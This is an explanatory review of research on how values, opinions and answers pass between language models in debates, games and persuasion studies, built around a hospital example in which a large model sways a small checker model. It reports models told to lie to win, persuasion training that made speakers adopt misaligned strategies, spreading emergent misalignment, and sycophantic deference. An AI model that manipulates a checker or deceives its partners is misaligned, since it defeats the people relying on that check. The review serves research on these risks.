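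How much a model's scores moved depended at least as much on the value as on the model. For Qwen3 8B, three of the values that the researchers examined closely had slopes of 0.28, 0.59 and 0.98, a wider range than that of the five models' averages. Its scores for true friendship and self-discipline moved little, while those for being influential and preserving one's public image moved a lot. An experiment that tests only one value could therefore make the same model look firm or easily swayed, depending on the value chosen.

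A steep slope doesn't show that the listener adopted a value. The listener had not yet given an answer when it was prompted to examine the other agents' responses and write an updated one, so it may have summarized what it read. Liu and colleagues describe the slope as a way to compare models under one procedure, and say that it concerns the values a model expresses, not any stored inside it.

They also tested a writing task in which one agent planned a text, another drafted it and a third revised it. Only the planner received an instruction expressing a value, but the value remained almost as strong in the final text. The hospital's small model could likewise pass on the haste in a plan it edited without becoming hastier itself.

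### Playing against malicious partners

In *Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits*, Chang, Luss and colleagues (2026) tested whether antisocial tendencies spread when models play games together. Three players running on the same model played five rounds of a game such as the prisoner's dilemma, where each player can gain by betraying the others but all do well if all cooperate. They talked before each decision. In the ordinary version, all three had a prompt describing a competitive player. In the mixed version, one player kept that prompt, another was told to value cooperation and honesty, and the third was told to win by any means, including lying.

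Before and after the games, the researchers asked the player with the ordinary prompt yes-or-no questions about 12 traits. Four of the traits were antisocial, such as believing that the ends justify the means. Averaging the changes in those four traits gives these figures, in percentage points:

| Model | Ordinary partners | Mixed partners | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +10.5 | +35.0 | +24.5 |
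| DeepSeek-V3.2 | +13.5 | +22.8 | +9.3 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | +0.3 | +1.8 | +1.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | −7.8 | −6.5 | +1.3 |

The malicious partner affected Llama a lot and Qwen very little, although the two models are almost the same size. DeepSeek-V3.2 is several times larger than any of the others and still changed considerably, though more than half of its increase occurred even without a malicious partner. The mixed games also included a cooperative player, which may have offset some of the malicious player's influence.

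Llama 3.3 70B had the lowest susceptibility in *ValueFlow*, so a model that resists other agents' stated values can still change a lot after playing against them. Being betrayed for several rounds may affect a model's values more than reading another agent's opinion. These questions covered many more situations than a single moral verdict, but the game was still in the model's context when it answered them. Llama may have answered while still in the role of competitor. The experiment doesn't show whether the change would outlast the game.

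Repeating the player's original prompt before every response increased Llama's average rise on the four traits from 35 points to 42. That prompt described a competitive player and left out the cooperative tendencies Llama had shown beforehand. When the researchers added statements expressing those tendencies, such as one about the importance of treating people with kindness, the average rise was only 10 points. Reminding the hospital's small model that it puts caution first might therefore help more than reminding it that it is a patching assistant.

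### Opinions that barely move

In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (September 2026), Qian found that debate rarely changed models' opinions. Committees of two or three models discussed 50 survey questions on political and social issues, such as whether university matters more for boys than for girls. Some committees used copies of one model, some used three GPT-5.6 models, and some mixed GPT-5.6 Terra with Qwen3.8-27B and Inkling, a model from Thinking Machines. Depending on the committee, members kept their initial answer in 92.2% to 96.6% of comparisons.

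Members' statements to each other changed much more. Qian told them to be friendly in some turns and to challenge their partner in others. They reported strong agreement in 71% to 96% of the friendly replies and 10% to 19% of the hostile ones. In another test, Qian secretly told one member of a mixed pair to oppose its partner. The partner then expressed disagreement in 76% of its replies, up from 26%. But it changed its chosen option in only 7.7% of cases, compared with 6.4% without the instruction.

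A model could keep its chosen option but lose some confidence in its reasons. Qian asked Qwen3.8-27B to rate its earlier statement from 1 to 7, once after reading the forced objection and once after neutral filler. It gave an average rating of 5.54 after the objection and 6.76 after the filler. Inkling's ratings differed by only 0.2. Counting changed options would not show this difference between the two models.

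The debate partner may also have affected how often a model changed its option. GPT-5.6 Terra changed its option in about 5% of two-member debates with its own copies, 12.4% of those with other GPT-5.6 models, and 6.6% of those with models from other developers. These figures come from only 50 questions, so the pattern needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

### Why the rates differ so much

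Qian's figure of under 8% and the 89% of disputed verdicts that Gemini changed against GPT-4.1 are compatible. They differ partly because Qian's figure also counts the many cases where committee members already agreed. If two models disagree on 10 questions out of 100 and one gives way on 5, it has changed 5% of its answers but 50% of the disputed ones. After a reply that disagreed with them, members of Qian's two-member committees changed their option in roughly 11% to 22% of turns, which is well above the overall rate but still far below Gemini's.

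Differences between the questions explain some of the rest. Sachdeva and van Nuenen picked the dilemmas that divided people most, while some of Qian's questions have an answer that nearly any current model would give. This resembles the difference between the ambiguous and clear scenarios in the study by Huang, Pi and Mougan. Qian's models are also newer than the three in the Reddit debates and, unlike them, reason before they reply.

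Whether the listener has already committed to an answer also matters. Qwen3.8-27B gave the option it would later choose a probability of 46% before it had stated any answer, and 93% at its next turn, with its own answer in the context. For Inkling, the figures were 78% and 99%. Qian attributes these increases to having stated an answer, not to the debate. The listeners in *ValueFlow* had not committed to an answer, which may be one reason other agents' responses affected them so strongly.

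The measures also aren't interchangeable. With a slope of 0.6, a listener's score could fall from 9 to 6 and still indicate support for the value, so a study that counted only yes-or-no answers would record no change. A 25-point shift on a trait means the model answered a quarter of the questions about it differently, and those questions may all be unrelated to the subject the models discussed. An experimenter comparing two models has to use the same questions and measure for both.

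### The missing experiment

As of early December 2026, no published study seems to have used the crossed design described earlier to train opposing values into models of different sizes, let them talk and measure how far each one's values shifted. So there is no direct evidence on whether a larger or abler model spreads its trained values to a weaker one in conversation.

The conversations that Liscio and colleagues studied come closest, because Gemma played the user with two sizes of Llama 3.1 as the assistant. The user's opening message was the same whichever value it later promoted, so if the assistant's score drifted differently after the first turn depending on that value, the difference should mostly reflect the user's influence.

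Their results allow six comparisons in which only the user's side changes, while the assistant has either no prompt or the same prompt both times. In all six, the large Llama's drift depended more on the user's side than the small Llama's did. Switching the user's side changed the drift by about 0.7 points on average for the large model and 0.35 for the small one. If larger models held their values more firmly, we would expect the opposite. The result also fits the Gemma results in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, where the larger models' internal representations changed more.

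This doesn't establish that larger models' values are easier to change. Each Llama had its own probe, so a point may not mean quite the same thing for both. The values came from prompts, and only one model played the user. The study measured only the assistant, so it can't show whether the large Llama would also have moved its partner further.

*Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) describes another experiment in which trained tendencies spread, but through training instead of conversation. Researchers fine-tuned the original GPT-4.1 on self-descriptions from a version that had become broadly misaligned after narrow fine-tuning on unpopular aesthetic preferences. The newly trained model misbehaved slightly more often than the misaligned version, mainly in tasks where it acted as an agent. Both models started as GPT-4.1, so the experiment doesn't test the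 effect of a gap in size or ability.

Anyone running the missing experiment would have to check that the training works at every model size. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) tested the same training methods on models with 1.7 billion and 3 billion parameters. At 3 billion, one method brought the model's ranking of values closer to those of leading models, with an overlap score of 0.69, compared with 0.51 expected by chance. At 1.7 billion, this shift didn't appear, and the scores were between 0.36 and 0.39.

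Training a value can also change how a model responds to disagreement. In *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour*, Arora, Schluter and colleagues (2026) found that fine-tuning a model on one value also changed how it expressed related and sometimes opposing values. Every value they trained also made the models more validating and sycophantic. If training for caution increases sycophancy more than training for speed does, the cautious model will be easier to persuade, whatever its size. To check for this, the experimenter could test how readily each model gives way on an unrelated subject before the two discuss anything related to those values.

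## Varying persuasive skill

Two models of the same size can differ greatly in persuasive skill, and developers can change a model's skill without changing its size. If the hospital's large model won because it argues well, a small model trained to argue might have won too. Researchers have varied skill by telling a model to persuade, switching its reasoning on or off, training the speaker, and training the listener. Training either model has clear effects, but simply telling a model to persuade does little. All of this evidence concerns factual answers and opinions, not values.

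*Measuring and Improving Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024) found that larger models were generally more persuasive, but that targeted training could make small ones much more persuasive. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) reviews research on persuading people, including a study with 76,977 participants and 19 models, and concludes that training method matters more than size.

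### Ability and willingness to persuade

It is hard to choose a skilled speaker from a published score, because tests of persuasion rank models differently. Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie (2026), in *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation*, ran 15 models through nine published tests, and seven different models came first on at least one. Across the eight tests that gave reliable scores, the average correlation between two tests' rankings was 0.25 for all the models and zero for the five frontier models.

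A model's persuasion score depends on both how well it persuades and whether it is willing to try. Claude Fable 5.1 was in the top two on four of the five tests of honest persuasion but in the bottom two on all three reliable tests of manipulation, where it mostly declined the task. In one of those three tests, models had to argue for a false claim. GPT-5.6 Sol corrected the claim in 64% of its paragraphs, but when it argued as asked, it succeeded 91% of the time, compared with a median of 63% for all the models.

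Some tests also barely distinguish persuasive skill from general ability. Scores for changing a listener's opinion had a rank correlation of 0.90 with a measure of knowledge and instruction-following, while the correlation for persuading a listener to donate money was −0.04. An experimenter who wants to vary persuasive skill alone should therefore compare a model with an altered version of itself.

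### Telling a model to persuade

The easiest way to alter a persuader is to add an instruction to its prompt, and *To Manipulate or Not* tested this in the 480 climate debates described earlier. The persuader argued that climate change has mainly human causes, argued that it has mainly natural causes, or took a neutral position. In half of the debates, its prompt also told it to manipulate and persuade its partner. Each of the four ordered pairings of GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite had 120 debates of 20 rounds.

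The gap between the two models' opinions grew by 0.23 points without the instruction and shrank by 0.21 points with it. This difference could be due to chance (p = 0.063). It was in the same direction in all four pairings, so a modest effect is possible, but in none of them was it clearly different from zero.

A narrower gap wouldn't prove that the target had been persuaded, either. When Luna tried to persuade Gemini, the instruction was followed by a larger change in Luna's own opinion, by 0.62 points. The target's average change isn't informative here, because it combines debates in which the persuaders argued for opposite conclusions. Separating the debates by the persuader's stance avoids this problem (6 means mainly human causes):

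| Persuader's assigned stance | Target before | Target after | Persuader before | Persuader after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human causes | 5.28 | 5.02 | 5.94 | 5.16 |
| Neutral | 5.34 | 4.89 | 3.86 | 4.58 |
| Natural causes | 5.33 | 4.81 | 2.59 | 3.89 |

Targets that heard the case for human causes ended only 0.21 points above those that heard the opposite case. Meanwhile, the gap between the persuaders on the two sides shrank from 3.35 points to 1.27, so they gave up much more of their assigned positions than they passed on to their targets.

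The results for each pairing are below. Positive shifts are towards human causes, and a positive change in the gap means the two models moved apart.

| Target | Persuader | Target's shift | Persuader's shift | Change in gap (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luna | Luna | −0.11 | +1.23 | −1.26 (−1.52 to −0.99) |
| Gemini | Gemini | −0.63 | +0.07 | −0.25 (−0.69 to 0.19) |
| Luna | Gemini | +0.03 | −0.79 | +0.83 (0.36 to 1.31) |
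| Gemini | Luna | −0.93 | +1.16 | +0.70 (0.16 to 1.24) |

Most of the movement that makes the models in mixed pairs seem to push each other away also happened when each model was paired with its own copy. As persuader, Luna rose about as much against Gemini as against its own copy, although Gemini targets began 1.2 points lower than Luna targets. Luna was probably returning to its usual view rather than following its partner. Gemini as target fell with both partners. Only Gemini as persuader moved very differently depending on its partner, barely changing against its own copy but falling by 0.79 points against Luna.

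A model's own view can also affect how well it argues. In *Persuade Me if You Can*, Bozdag, Mehri and colleagues (2025) told every speaker to argue for a claim, whether or not it agreed. Most speakers were more persuasive when they agreed. A model trained to put speed first may therefore argue better for speed than for caution, and an experimenter could mistake this effect of its values for general skill. Swapping the two models' values, as described earlier, would reveal the mistake.

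### Switching reasoning on or off

Some models can write out their reasoning before they answer, and users can often switch this off. Doing so doesn't change the weights, so any difference must come from the reasoning. In *Disagreements in Reasoning*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) tested seven models, three of them both with and without reasoning, and had them try to persuade one another in pairs. On factual multiple-choice questions, the speaker argued for a wrong answer after the listener had answered correctly on its own.

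Listeners were harder to persuade when they reasoned before answering. Reasoning lowered the rate at which they adopted the wrong answer by an average of 7.8 percentage points, and by 29.7 points when the speaker's message included its own reasoning. Listeners that didn't reason had to reply immediately with a single letter, so the difference is partly due to their having no chance to think.

Turning on reasoning for the speaker lowered the persuasion rate by 7.4 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1.9 points for Qwen3 32B, but raised it by 2.1 points for Hunyuan 7B. Showing the listener the speaker's reasoning had a much larger effect, raising the rate by 21 points on average.

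Zhao and colleagues attribute that gain to the logic of the reasoning, but their own follow-up test suggests that length explains most of it:

| What the speaker's message included | Listeners persuaded |
|---|---|
| Argument only | 46.3% |
| Argument and the speaker's own reasoning | 65.8% |
| Argument and meaningless filler of the same length | 62.3% |
| Argument and another model's mismatched reasoning | 32.4% |

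Filler produced about four-fifths of the gain. Content still mattered, since an argument was less persuasive with reasoning that didn't fit it than with no reasoning. Hao and colleagues found that irrelevant text had a similar effect on GPT-4o but not on DeepSeek.

The study also compared models of different ability, as measured by their mathematics scores. Weaker models were easier to persuade, but they persuaded others almost as well as stronger models did. In the earlier equation for influence, this would mean that $r$ (how much ability increases a listener's resistance) is large and $s$ (how much ability increases a speaker's persuasiveness) is small.

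The factual questions may exaggerate this pattern. The researchers used only questions that each listener had already answered correctly, and a weak model's correct answers include more lucky guesses, which it has less basis for defending. They also made option A the correct answer every time, so a model that tends to choose A would seem hard to persuade. But the pattern is more credible because it was similar for opinions, which have no right answer to guess.

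Opinions changed more easily than factual answers. This may be because listeners had less knowledge to rely on, but the task was also easier. If a listener began by supporting or opposing a claim, the speaker only had to move the listener to neutral.

### Training the speaker

Training can improve a model's persuasion more directly. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* tested this after comparing speakers without this training. In that comparison, the listener, Llama 3.1 8B, gave its stance on a scale from 1 to 7. Over three rounds, DeepSeek-R1 raised it by 1.27 points, Claude 3.7 Sonnet by 1.04 and GPT-4o by 0.62.

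The study concludes that larger models persuade better, but its only comparison within a model family gives little support for this. Llama 3.3 70B raised the stance by 0.44 points and Llama 3.1 8B by 0.42. The two Llamas are different versions, and the smaller one was speaking to a copy of itself, so the results differ in more than model size. Still, DeepSeek-R1's training probably explains much of its large lead over Llama 70B.

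The researchers then trained Llama 3.2 3B by reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earns a reward. The small model wrote a message, the 8-billion-parameter Llama read it and chose a stance, and the reward was

$$r = v(a) - \hat{v}(\mu_0)$$

Here $v(a)$ is the score of the stance the listener chose, and $\hat{v}(\mu_0)$ is the score expected from the listener's prior belief. Training changed only the speaker's weights. The hospital would train its large model in a similar way if it rewarded that model whenever the small one approved a plan.

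The researchers tested the trained speaker on its training partner and on two listeners it had never met. They tried two training methods with similar results, and the table gives one of them, with gains over three rounds:

| Listener | 3B speaker before training | 3B speaker after training | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.21 | 0.38 | 1.27 |
| Mistral 7B | 1.34 | 1.67 | 1.81 |
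| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.80 | 0.86 | 1.06 |

Training brought the 3-billion-parameter speaker nearly up to Llama 70B's level with the Llama listener, and it also helped with the other two listeners. But even untrained, the speaker moved Mistral further than DeepSeek-R1 moved Llama. By the method described earlier, differences between listeners account for 66% of the variation in the nine scores, differences between speakers for 24%, and particular pairings for 10%. The speakers ranged from an untrained 3-billion-parameter model to DeepSeek-R1, while the listeners were all about the same size.

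Which listener resisted most also depended on the speaker. The untrained speaker had much less effect on Llama than on Qwen, but DeepSeek-R1 had more effect on Llama. A hospital that tested candidate checkers only against weak speakers could therefore choose the wrong one.

Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026) found a similar spread in *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion*. They based the speaker's rewards on the listener's beliefs during the conversation, not only on its final decision. The trained speaker succeeded 75% of the time with GPT-5.6 Luna, 52% with Qwen3 14B and 45% with Claude Haiku 4.5.

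Persuasive skill can change decisions even when the listener reasons perfectly and keeps its values. *Towards Strategic Persuasion* builds on Bayesian persuasion, an economic theory in which a sender chooses what information to reveal and a rational receiver updates its beliefs. Suppose the small hospital model thinks there is a 30% chance that tonight's rollout is safe, and approves only rollouts that are at least 50% likely to be safe. It won't approve this one without further information.

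Now the large model proposes a test that every safe rollout passes, along with three in seven unsafe ones. The small model knows these rates. A rollout passes with probability

$$0.3 + 0.7 \times \tfrac{3}{7} = 0.6$$

After a pass, the chance that the rollout is safe is $0.3/0.6 = 50\%$, just enough for approval. After a failure, it is zero. The small model approves 60% of rollouts instead of none, but its average belief that a rollout is safe is still $0.6 \times 50\% = 30\%$, and its threshold for approval hasn't changed. An experimenter who counted approvals might conclude that the small model had become less cautious, but approvals rose only because the large model chose a test that would increase them.

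Training a speaker to persuade can change its conduct as well as its skill. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) found that Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters used misaligned strategies more often after being rewarded only for successful persuasion, including on persuasion tasks outside the training. Penalising those strategies and starting from a better-prepared model gave a better balance between persuasiveness and good conduct. In an experiment on values, the experimenter would have to retest the speaker's values after training, since the training may have made it less honest as well as more persuasive.

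### Training the listener

A model that always resists persuasion is easy to create but not very useful. *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion* (2024) trained some models only to resist persuasion, some only to accept it, and some to do whichever was appropriate, a method called persuasion-balanced training. It used dialogues about trivia questions with known answers. Training for resistance alone made models worse at accepting corrections, and training for acceptance alone made them easier to mislead. Persuasion-balanced training did best when a test included both corrections and attempts to mislead.

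The study then paired a weaker 8-billion-parameter model with a stronger 70-billion-parameter one. Before the training, the order in which they answered largely determined whether the team performed like the stronger model or the weaker one. After balanced training, the stronger model consistently raised the weaker one's performance, and the study's measure of order dependence fell from 82.1% to 17.8%. The models' sizes did not change, so training them to respond differently to persuasion was enough to change which model influenced the other.

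Balanced training is harder to define for values. The method requires a way to tell which changes of mind are improvements, and its paper limits the goal to factual beliefs. Someone would have to decide whether a cautious model that comes to favour speed has been corrected or misled. Training a model to yield when its partner is right could also teach it to yield when its partner seems capable, even though a partner's skill at trivia is no reason to adopt its priorities.

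Tan, Chin and colleagues, in *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (2025), measured how well models accept correct arguments and resist misleading ones over three turns of persuasion. GPT-4o first answered 55.9% of questions correctly on a difficult knowledge test. Speakers arguing for the right answers raised this to 93.5%, and speakers arguing for wrong ones lowered it to 27.3%. GPT-4o gave up 85% of its wrong answers and 51% of its right ones, so it was somewhat selective but still easy to mislead. Training on both kinds of persuasion raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on safety questions under misleading persuasion from 4.2% to 76.5%.

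The same training may not work equally well on every model. In *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Belief*, Huang, Kwak and An (2026) trained models to recognise persuasive tactics while keeping their correct answers, and some benefited far more than others. If an experimenter trains both partners to resist but only one learns to, that model will dominate for a reason unrelated to its size.

Zhao and colleagues found that telling listeners to check messages for unsupported or purely rhetorical claims also made several models harder to persuade. But the speaker in that test, Llama 3 8B, always argued for a change the researchers wanted listeners to resist, so the test can't show whether the instruction made listeners reject good arguments too. The hospital would need to know this before giving its checker such an instruction, because a delay in installing a necessary fix can also cause harm.

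### What a fixed listener leaves out

Using the same listener for every speaker makes the comparison between speakers fair, and the ranking may also hold for other listeners. When Dementaviciute and colleagues replaced their usual listener, GPT-4.1 mini, with a Claude model in two of their tests, the new speaker rankings correlated with the old ones at 0.77 and 0.83.

Success rates carry over much less well from one benchmark to another. In *A Thousand Faces* (2026), DeepSeek wrote all the persuasive messages. When DeepSeek also played the listener, plain messages succeeded 99.3% of the time on one older benchmark and 19.5% on the study's new one, which gives its simulated listeners more detailed backgrounds. The benchmarks also use different procedures, so the listeners may not explain the whole difference. Still, a success rate is weak evidence of a speaker's skill without a description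 of whom it was persuading and how.

A more basic problem for studying direction is that these experiments don't measure the speaker's own movement. Suppose $p_A$ is how many points model A's skill adds to its partner's movement, and $q_A$ is how many points A's resistance subtracts from its own. As with the earlier equation for influence, the general level drops out, and A's dominance over B is

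$$I_{A\to B} - I_{B\to A} = (p_A - p_B) + (q_A - q_B)$$

A test with a fixed listener estimates only differences in persuasive skill, $p$. If training adds 10 points to a speaker's skill but also makes it 10 points easier to persuade, the test will show a clear improvement even though the speaker's dominance over other models hasn't changed. This is plausible, since training a model to respond closely to its partner's concerns might also make it more likely to accept them. None of the studies that trained speakers measured whether the training made them easier to persuade.

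Bozdag and colleagues had five models take both roles. Their listeners rated their agreement with each claim from 1 to 5, on 961 debatable claims and 817 false ones. If $s_0$ is the first rating and $s_t$ the last, the score for a rise in agreement is

$$\frac{s_t - s_0}{5 - s_0}$$

This is the share of the possible rise that the speaker achieved, so moving a listener from 4 to 5 scores 1, while moving it from 1 to 4 scores only 0.75. Falls in agreement have a similar formula.

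The models' persuasiveness was fairly stable across false and debatable claims, but their susceptibility was not. Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4o were the most persuasive on both. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini resisted false claims much more than the other listeners did, but were easier to persuade on debatable ones. A listener's resistance to false claims may therefore be a poor guide to how it will respond on matters of opinion, and perhaps an even poorer guide to how it will respond on values.

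In the conversations about false claims, listeners may also have persuaded speakers. Listeners' agreement rose during the conversation, then fell when the researchers restated the original claim and asked for a final opinion. Bozdag and colleagues suggest that stronger listeners had persuaded weaker speakers to abandon the claim. Those listeners would then have been agreeing with the speakers' new position, which made it look as if the speakers had succeeded.

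The researchers also suggest that some listeners went along with the speaker under pressure and later returned to their own view. Only the listeners rated their agreement after each message, so it's impossible to tell from the scores how often each explanation was right. Having both models rate the original claim after every message would distinguish the two explanations. If the speaker's agreement fell, the listener had changed the speaker's mind; otherwise, the listener had probably just been going along.

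An experiment on values could vary persuasive skill and resistance to persuasion while keeping model size fixed. The experimenter would train one version of a model to persuade, one to resist persuasion, and one to do both, and would give a fourth version neither kind of training. Each version would have a cautious copy and a fast copy. Pairing every cautious copy with every fast one gives 16 pairs, or 32 conditions if each pair is run in both speaking orders. Comparing the conditions in which only one model was trained to persuade would show whether persuasive skill makes a model's value spread or only changes what its partner says about the patch.

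## Varying confidence and status

The hospital's large model may have prevailed because it sounded sure, or because its prompt called it the lead engineer. Neither advantage depends on ability, so a small model could have them too. Experimenters can vary three things: the speaker's stated confidence, the listener's certainty (how consistently it answers when alone), and the status that a label in the prompt gives either model. Researchers often call more than one of these "confidence", which makes some of their results look contradictory. The studies in this section measured factual answers, opinions, ratings of film reviews and predictions of who would win a debate, but not values.

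### What "perceived confidence" measures

*Herd Behavior* (Cho, Guntuku and Ungar, 2025) found that a listener switches its answer most often when it has low "self-confidence" and high "perceived confidence" in its peer. Before the listener sees any peer's answer, it assigns a probability to each option in a multiple-choice question. Self-confidence is the probability it gives to its own choice, and perceived confidence is the probability it gives to the option the peer later names. The peer gives only its answer, without indicating how sure it is.

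Suppose the listener gives option A a 50% chance, B 40% and C 10%, and so chooses A. If the peer answers B, self-confidence exceeds perceived confidence by only 10 points, and the listener is fairly likely to switch. If the peer answers C, the difference is 40 points and a switch is less likely. So the result is mainly about the listener, which switches more easily to an answer it nearly chose.

The main test put about 19,000 questions to GPT-4o mini. The model changed its answer 48% of the time when the peer named the model's second choice, and 29% of the time when the peer named the option the model ranked least likely. The second choice also had more effect in a check on five OpenAI models. Still, 29% is a high rate, and on two opinion surveys the least likely option changed more than half of GPT-4o mini's answers, so the model seems to have been inclined to switch whatever the peer answered.

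### Why consistent models can be easy to move

Laustsen and colleagues seem to have found the opposite, since their more consistent models tended to be easier to influence (the rank correlation of 0.61 mentioned earlier). On sarcasm, Gemma 27B, the most susceptible model, gave the same label in all ten runs for about 98% of comments. GPT-OSS, the least susceptible, did so for only 42%.

Most of the conflict arises because Cho and colleagues compared different questions put to the same model, while the correlation compares different models. One model might give way on 80% of the questions it answers with high confidence and 95% of those it answers with low confidence, and another on 20% and 40%. Both give way more often when their confidence is low. But if the first has high confidence on nearly every question and the second on very few, the first will still give way far more often, even though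 it is the more consistent model.

The correlation is also uncertain. It seems to rest on 12 points, from four models on three tasks, and every model except GPT-OSS was consistent on 92% to 99% of items. Ten runs are also a coarse test of consistency, because a model that gives an answer 95% of the time will still give it in all ten runs about 60% of the time.

Some disagreement between the findings remains even within a single model. For GPT-OSS, the more often it had given an answer alone, the more often it gave that answer after a peer argued for it, as Cho and colleagues would predict. The other three large models mostly ended up giving one answer every time, whatever they had answered alone. This may be because Laustsen and colleagues' speakers explained their answers. In a further test by Cho and colleagues, the listener saw several peers' views. On opinion questions, the balance between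 agreeing and disagreeing peers correlated with switching at −0.56 when the prompt gave only percentages, but at −0.15 when it gave each peer's reasons.

Other studies suggest that starting confidence predicts switching, but only weakly. *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (2026) tested how well starting confidence separates correct answers that a model later abandons from those it keeps. The median score was about 0.62, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, and scores ranged from below chance to about 0.9 across models and datasets. In the study by Hao and colleagues, answers that later switched to a peer's without any reasoning began with an average stated confidence of 96.7%, compared with 97.4% for answers that never changed.

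So the hospital's checker could give the same verdict ten times in a row and still change it as soon as another model objects. To find out how firm the verdict is, the hospital would have to test the checker with a model that objects.

### Stated confidence and performance

A model's stated chance of winning a debate can be badly wrong. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) ran 60 debates on policy questions among ten models. After each of its three speeches, a model privately bet from 0 to 100 on its chance of winning.

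The average bet was 72.9 after the opening speech, before either model had seen the other's case, and it rose to 83.3 by the end. Since only one side can win, the two bets should add up to about 100, but the final bets added up to about 167 on average. In 61.7% of debates, both models ended with bets above 75. Models debating copies of themselves also grew more confident, from 64.1 to 75.2. Even when the prompt told them that their chance of winning was exactly 50%, the average rose from 50.0 to 57.1.

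Prasad and Nguyen found no link between overconfidence and a model's size or benchmark scores. A 14-billion-parameter model's average opening bet that it would win was 79, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet's was 67. If listeners defer to whichever model sounds surer, a weaker model could easily persuade them. But the study didn't measure whether bets persuaded anyone, and in most of the debates the opponent never saw them. It also couldn't show which models judged their chances best, because the AI judges often disagreed about who had won. Betting on a win is also different from being confident in the position itself, which the experimenters had assigned.

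A model's stated confidence may not reveal that it has changed its answer. *Geometric Parrots* (2026) tested models that answer questions about images and found that three identical assertions could make a model abandon a correct answer with little change in its reported confidence. No model's average confidence moved by more than 0.079 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Asking a model to rate its confidence can make it easier to mislead. Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?*, gave six models up to four misleading messages about yes-or-no questions they had answered correctly. In one version, the models also rated their confidence from 0 to 5. Models were more likely to give way when their initial rating was lower, in line with the results above. But asking for ratings made models easier to mislead in 12 of the 18 combinations of model and dataset.

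The size of this effect varied widely. On a test about hate speech, Qwen 2.5 7B's resistance to the basic messages fell from 61% of cases to 5%. On general factual questions, Mistral 7B's resistance rose by 36 points. If two such models met in an experiment that asked both for ratings, the request alone could determine which one appeared dominant. The experimenter should therefore ask for ratings in a separate call and leave them out of the conversation.

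### Training models to state and use confidence

Confidence would be more useful if models stated it accurately and took their partners' confidence into account. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, trained Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B to do both. Five copies of a model debated questions with known answers for five rounds, and each copy attached a confidence from 0 to 10 to its answer. Leaving out scaling constants, the reward for a stated confidence $w$, converted to a number between 0 and 1, was

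$$r = z\log w + (1-z)\log(1-w)$$

where $z$ is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. Stating 0.9 costs a model 0.11 points when it is right and 2.30 when it is wrong. A model that is right 70% of the time does best by stating 0.7, so bluffing doesn't pay. A second reward, for correct answers, gave the copies a reason to use one another's ratings.

Zhu and colleagues also started some debates from a more varied set of answers, so that at least one was more likely to be right. To isolate the effect of confidence, they trained another version without the confidence reward. Averaging their results over six tests gives these accuracies:

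| Method | Qwen 2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary debate | 70.3% | 66.7% |
| Varied start, training without confidence | 74.0% | 70.0% |
| Varied start, training with confidence | 76.0% | 70.8% |

Confidence helped, but it accounts for only about 2 points of the gain for Qwen and 1 for Llama.

The copies in each debate had all had the same training, so the study doesn't show what happens when a trained model meets an overconfident model without that training. The trained model might defer more than it would have before training, because it has learned to give weight to high ratings. The method also can't be applied directly to values because, as with balanced training, there is no correct answer to supply $z$.

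### Senior experts and junior trainees

In *Status Hierarchies in Language Models*, Barkett (2026) tested whether a status label can determine which of two models defers to the other. The models each rated how positive a film review was on a scale from 0 to 1, saw each other's rating and could then revise their own. Barkett counted a model as deferring if its rating moved more than 0.01 towards its partner's first rating. Some prompts called one model a senior expert and team leader and the other a junior trainee. Each row of the table covers about 500 trials.

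| Pair | Labels | First model deferred | Second model deferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two copies of GPT-4.1 nano | Senior, junior | 24.1% | 59.2% |
| | Equal | 42.5% | 44.1% |
| GPT-4.1 nano and GPT-3.5 Turbo | Senior, junior | 37.1% | 77.6% |
| | Equal | 75.7% | 77.9% |
| | None | 75.8% | 75.4% |
| | Junior, senior | 77.1% | 74.1% |

Labels clearly affected deference between the two copies, with the one labeled junior deferring 35 percentage points more often than the one labeled senior. In the mixed pair, the weaker model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, deferred in 74% to 78% of trials regardless of its label. Barkett suggests that the models have some implicit sense of their relative ability that labels can't override. On this view, GPT-3.5 treats disagreement with a more capable model as a sign that its own answer is probably wrong.

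GPT-4.1 nano's behaviour counts against this explanation. If it had detected that GPT-3.5 was weaker, it should have deferred less to GPT-3.5 than to a copy of itself. But with equal labels, it deferred to GPT-3.5 much more, 75.7% of the time compared with about 43%. It's also hard to see how either model could have judged the other's ability, since each saw only one number and, in most conditions, a description of its partner's credentials.

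A simpler explanation is that GPT-3.5 readily defers to any partner and that labels have little effect on it. The final prompt encouraged deference by telling both models that taking a partner's judgment into account was legitimate and valuable. The obvious test would be to pair GPT-3.5 with a copy of itself, which Barkett didn't do. If it still deferred about 76% of the time, its partner's greater ability wouldn't be needed to explain the result.

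Much of the difference between the two kinds of pair may also come from how deference was measured. A model can defer only if the first ratings differ, and two copies will often give the same rating. Suppose every model moves towards its partner in 78% of the trials where their first ratings differ. If those ratings differ in 55% of trials for copies and 98% for the mixed pair, the deference rates will be 43% and 76%, almost exactly what Barkett found with equal labels. This problem doesn't affect the 35-point gap between the senior and junior copies, because whenever one of them could move towards its partner, so could the other.

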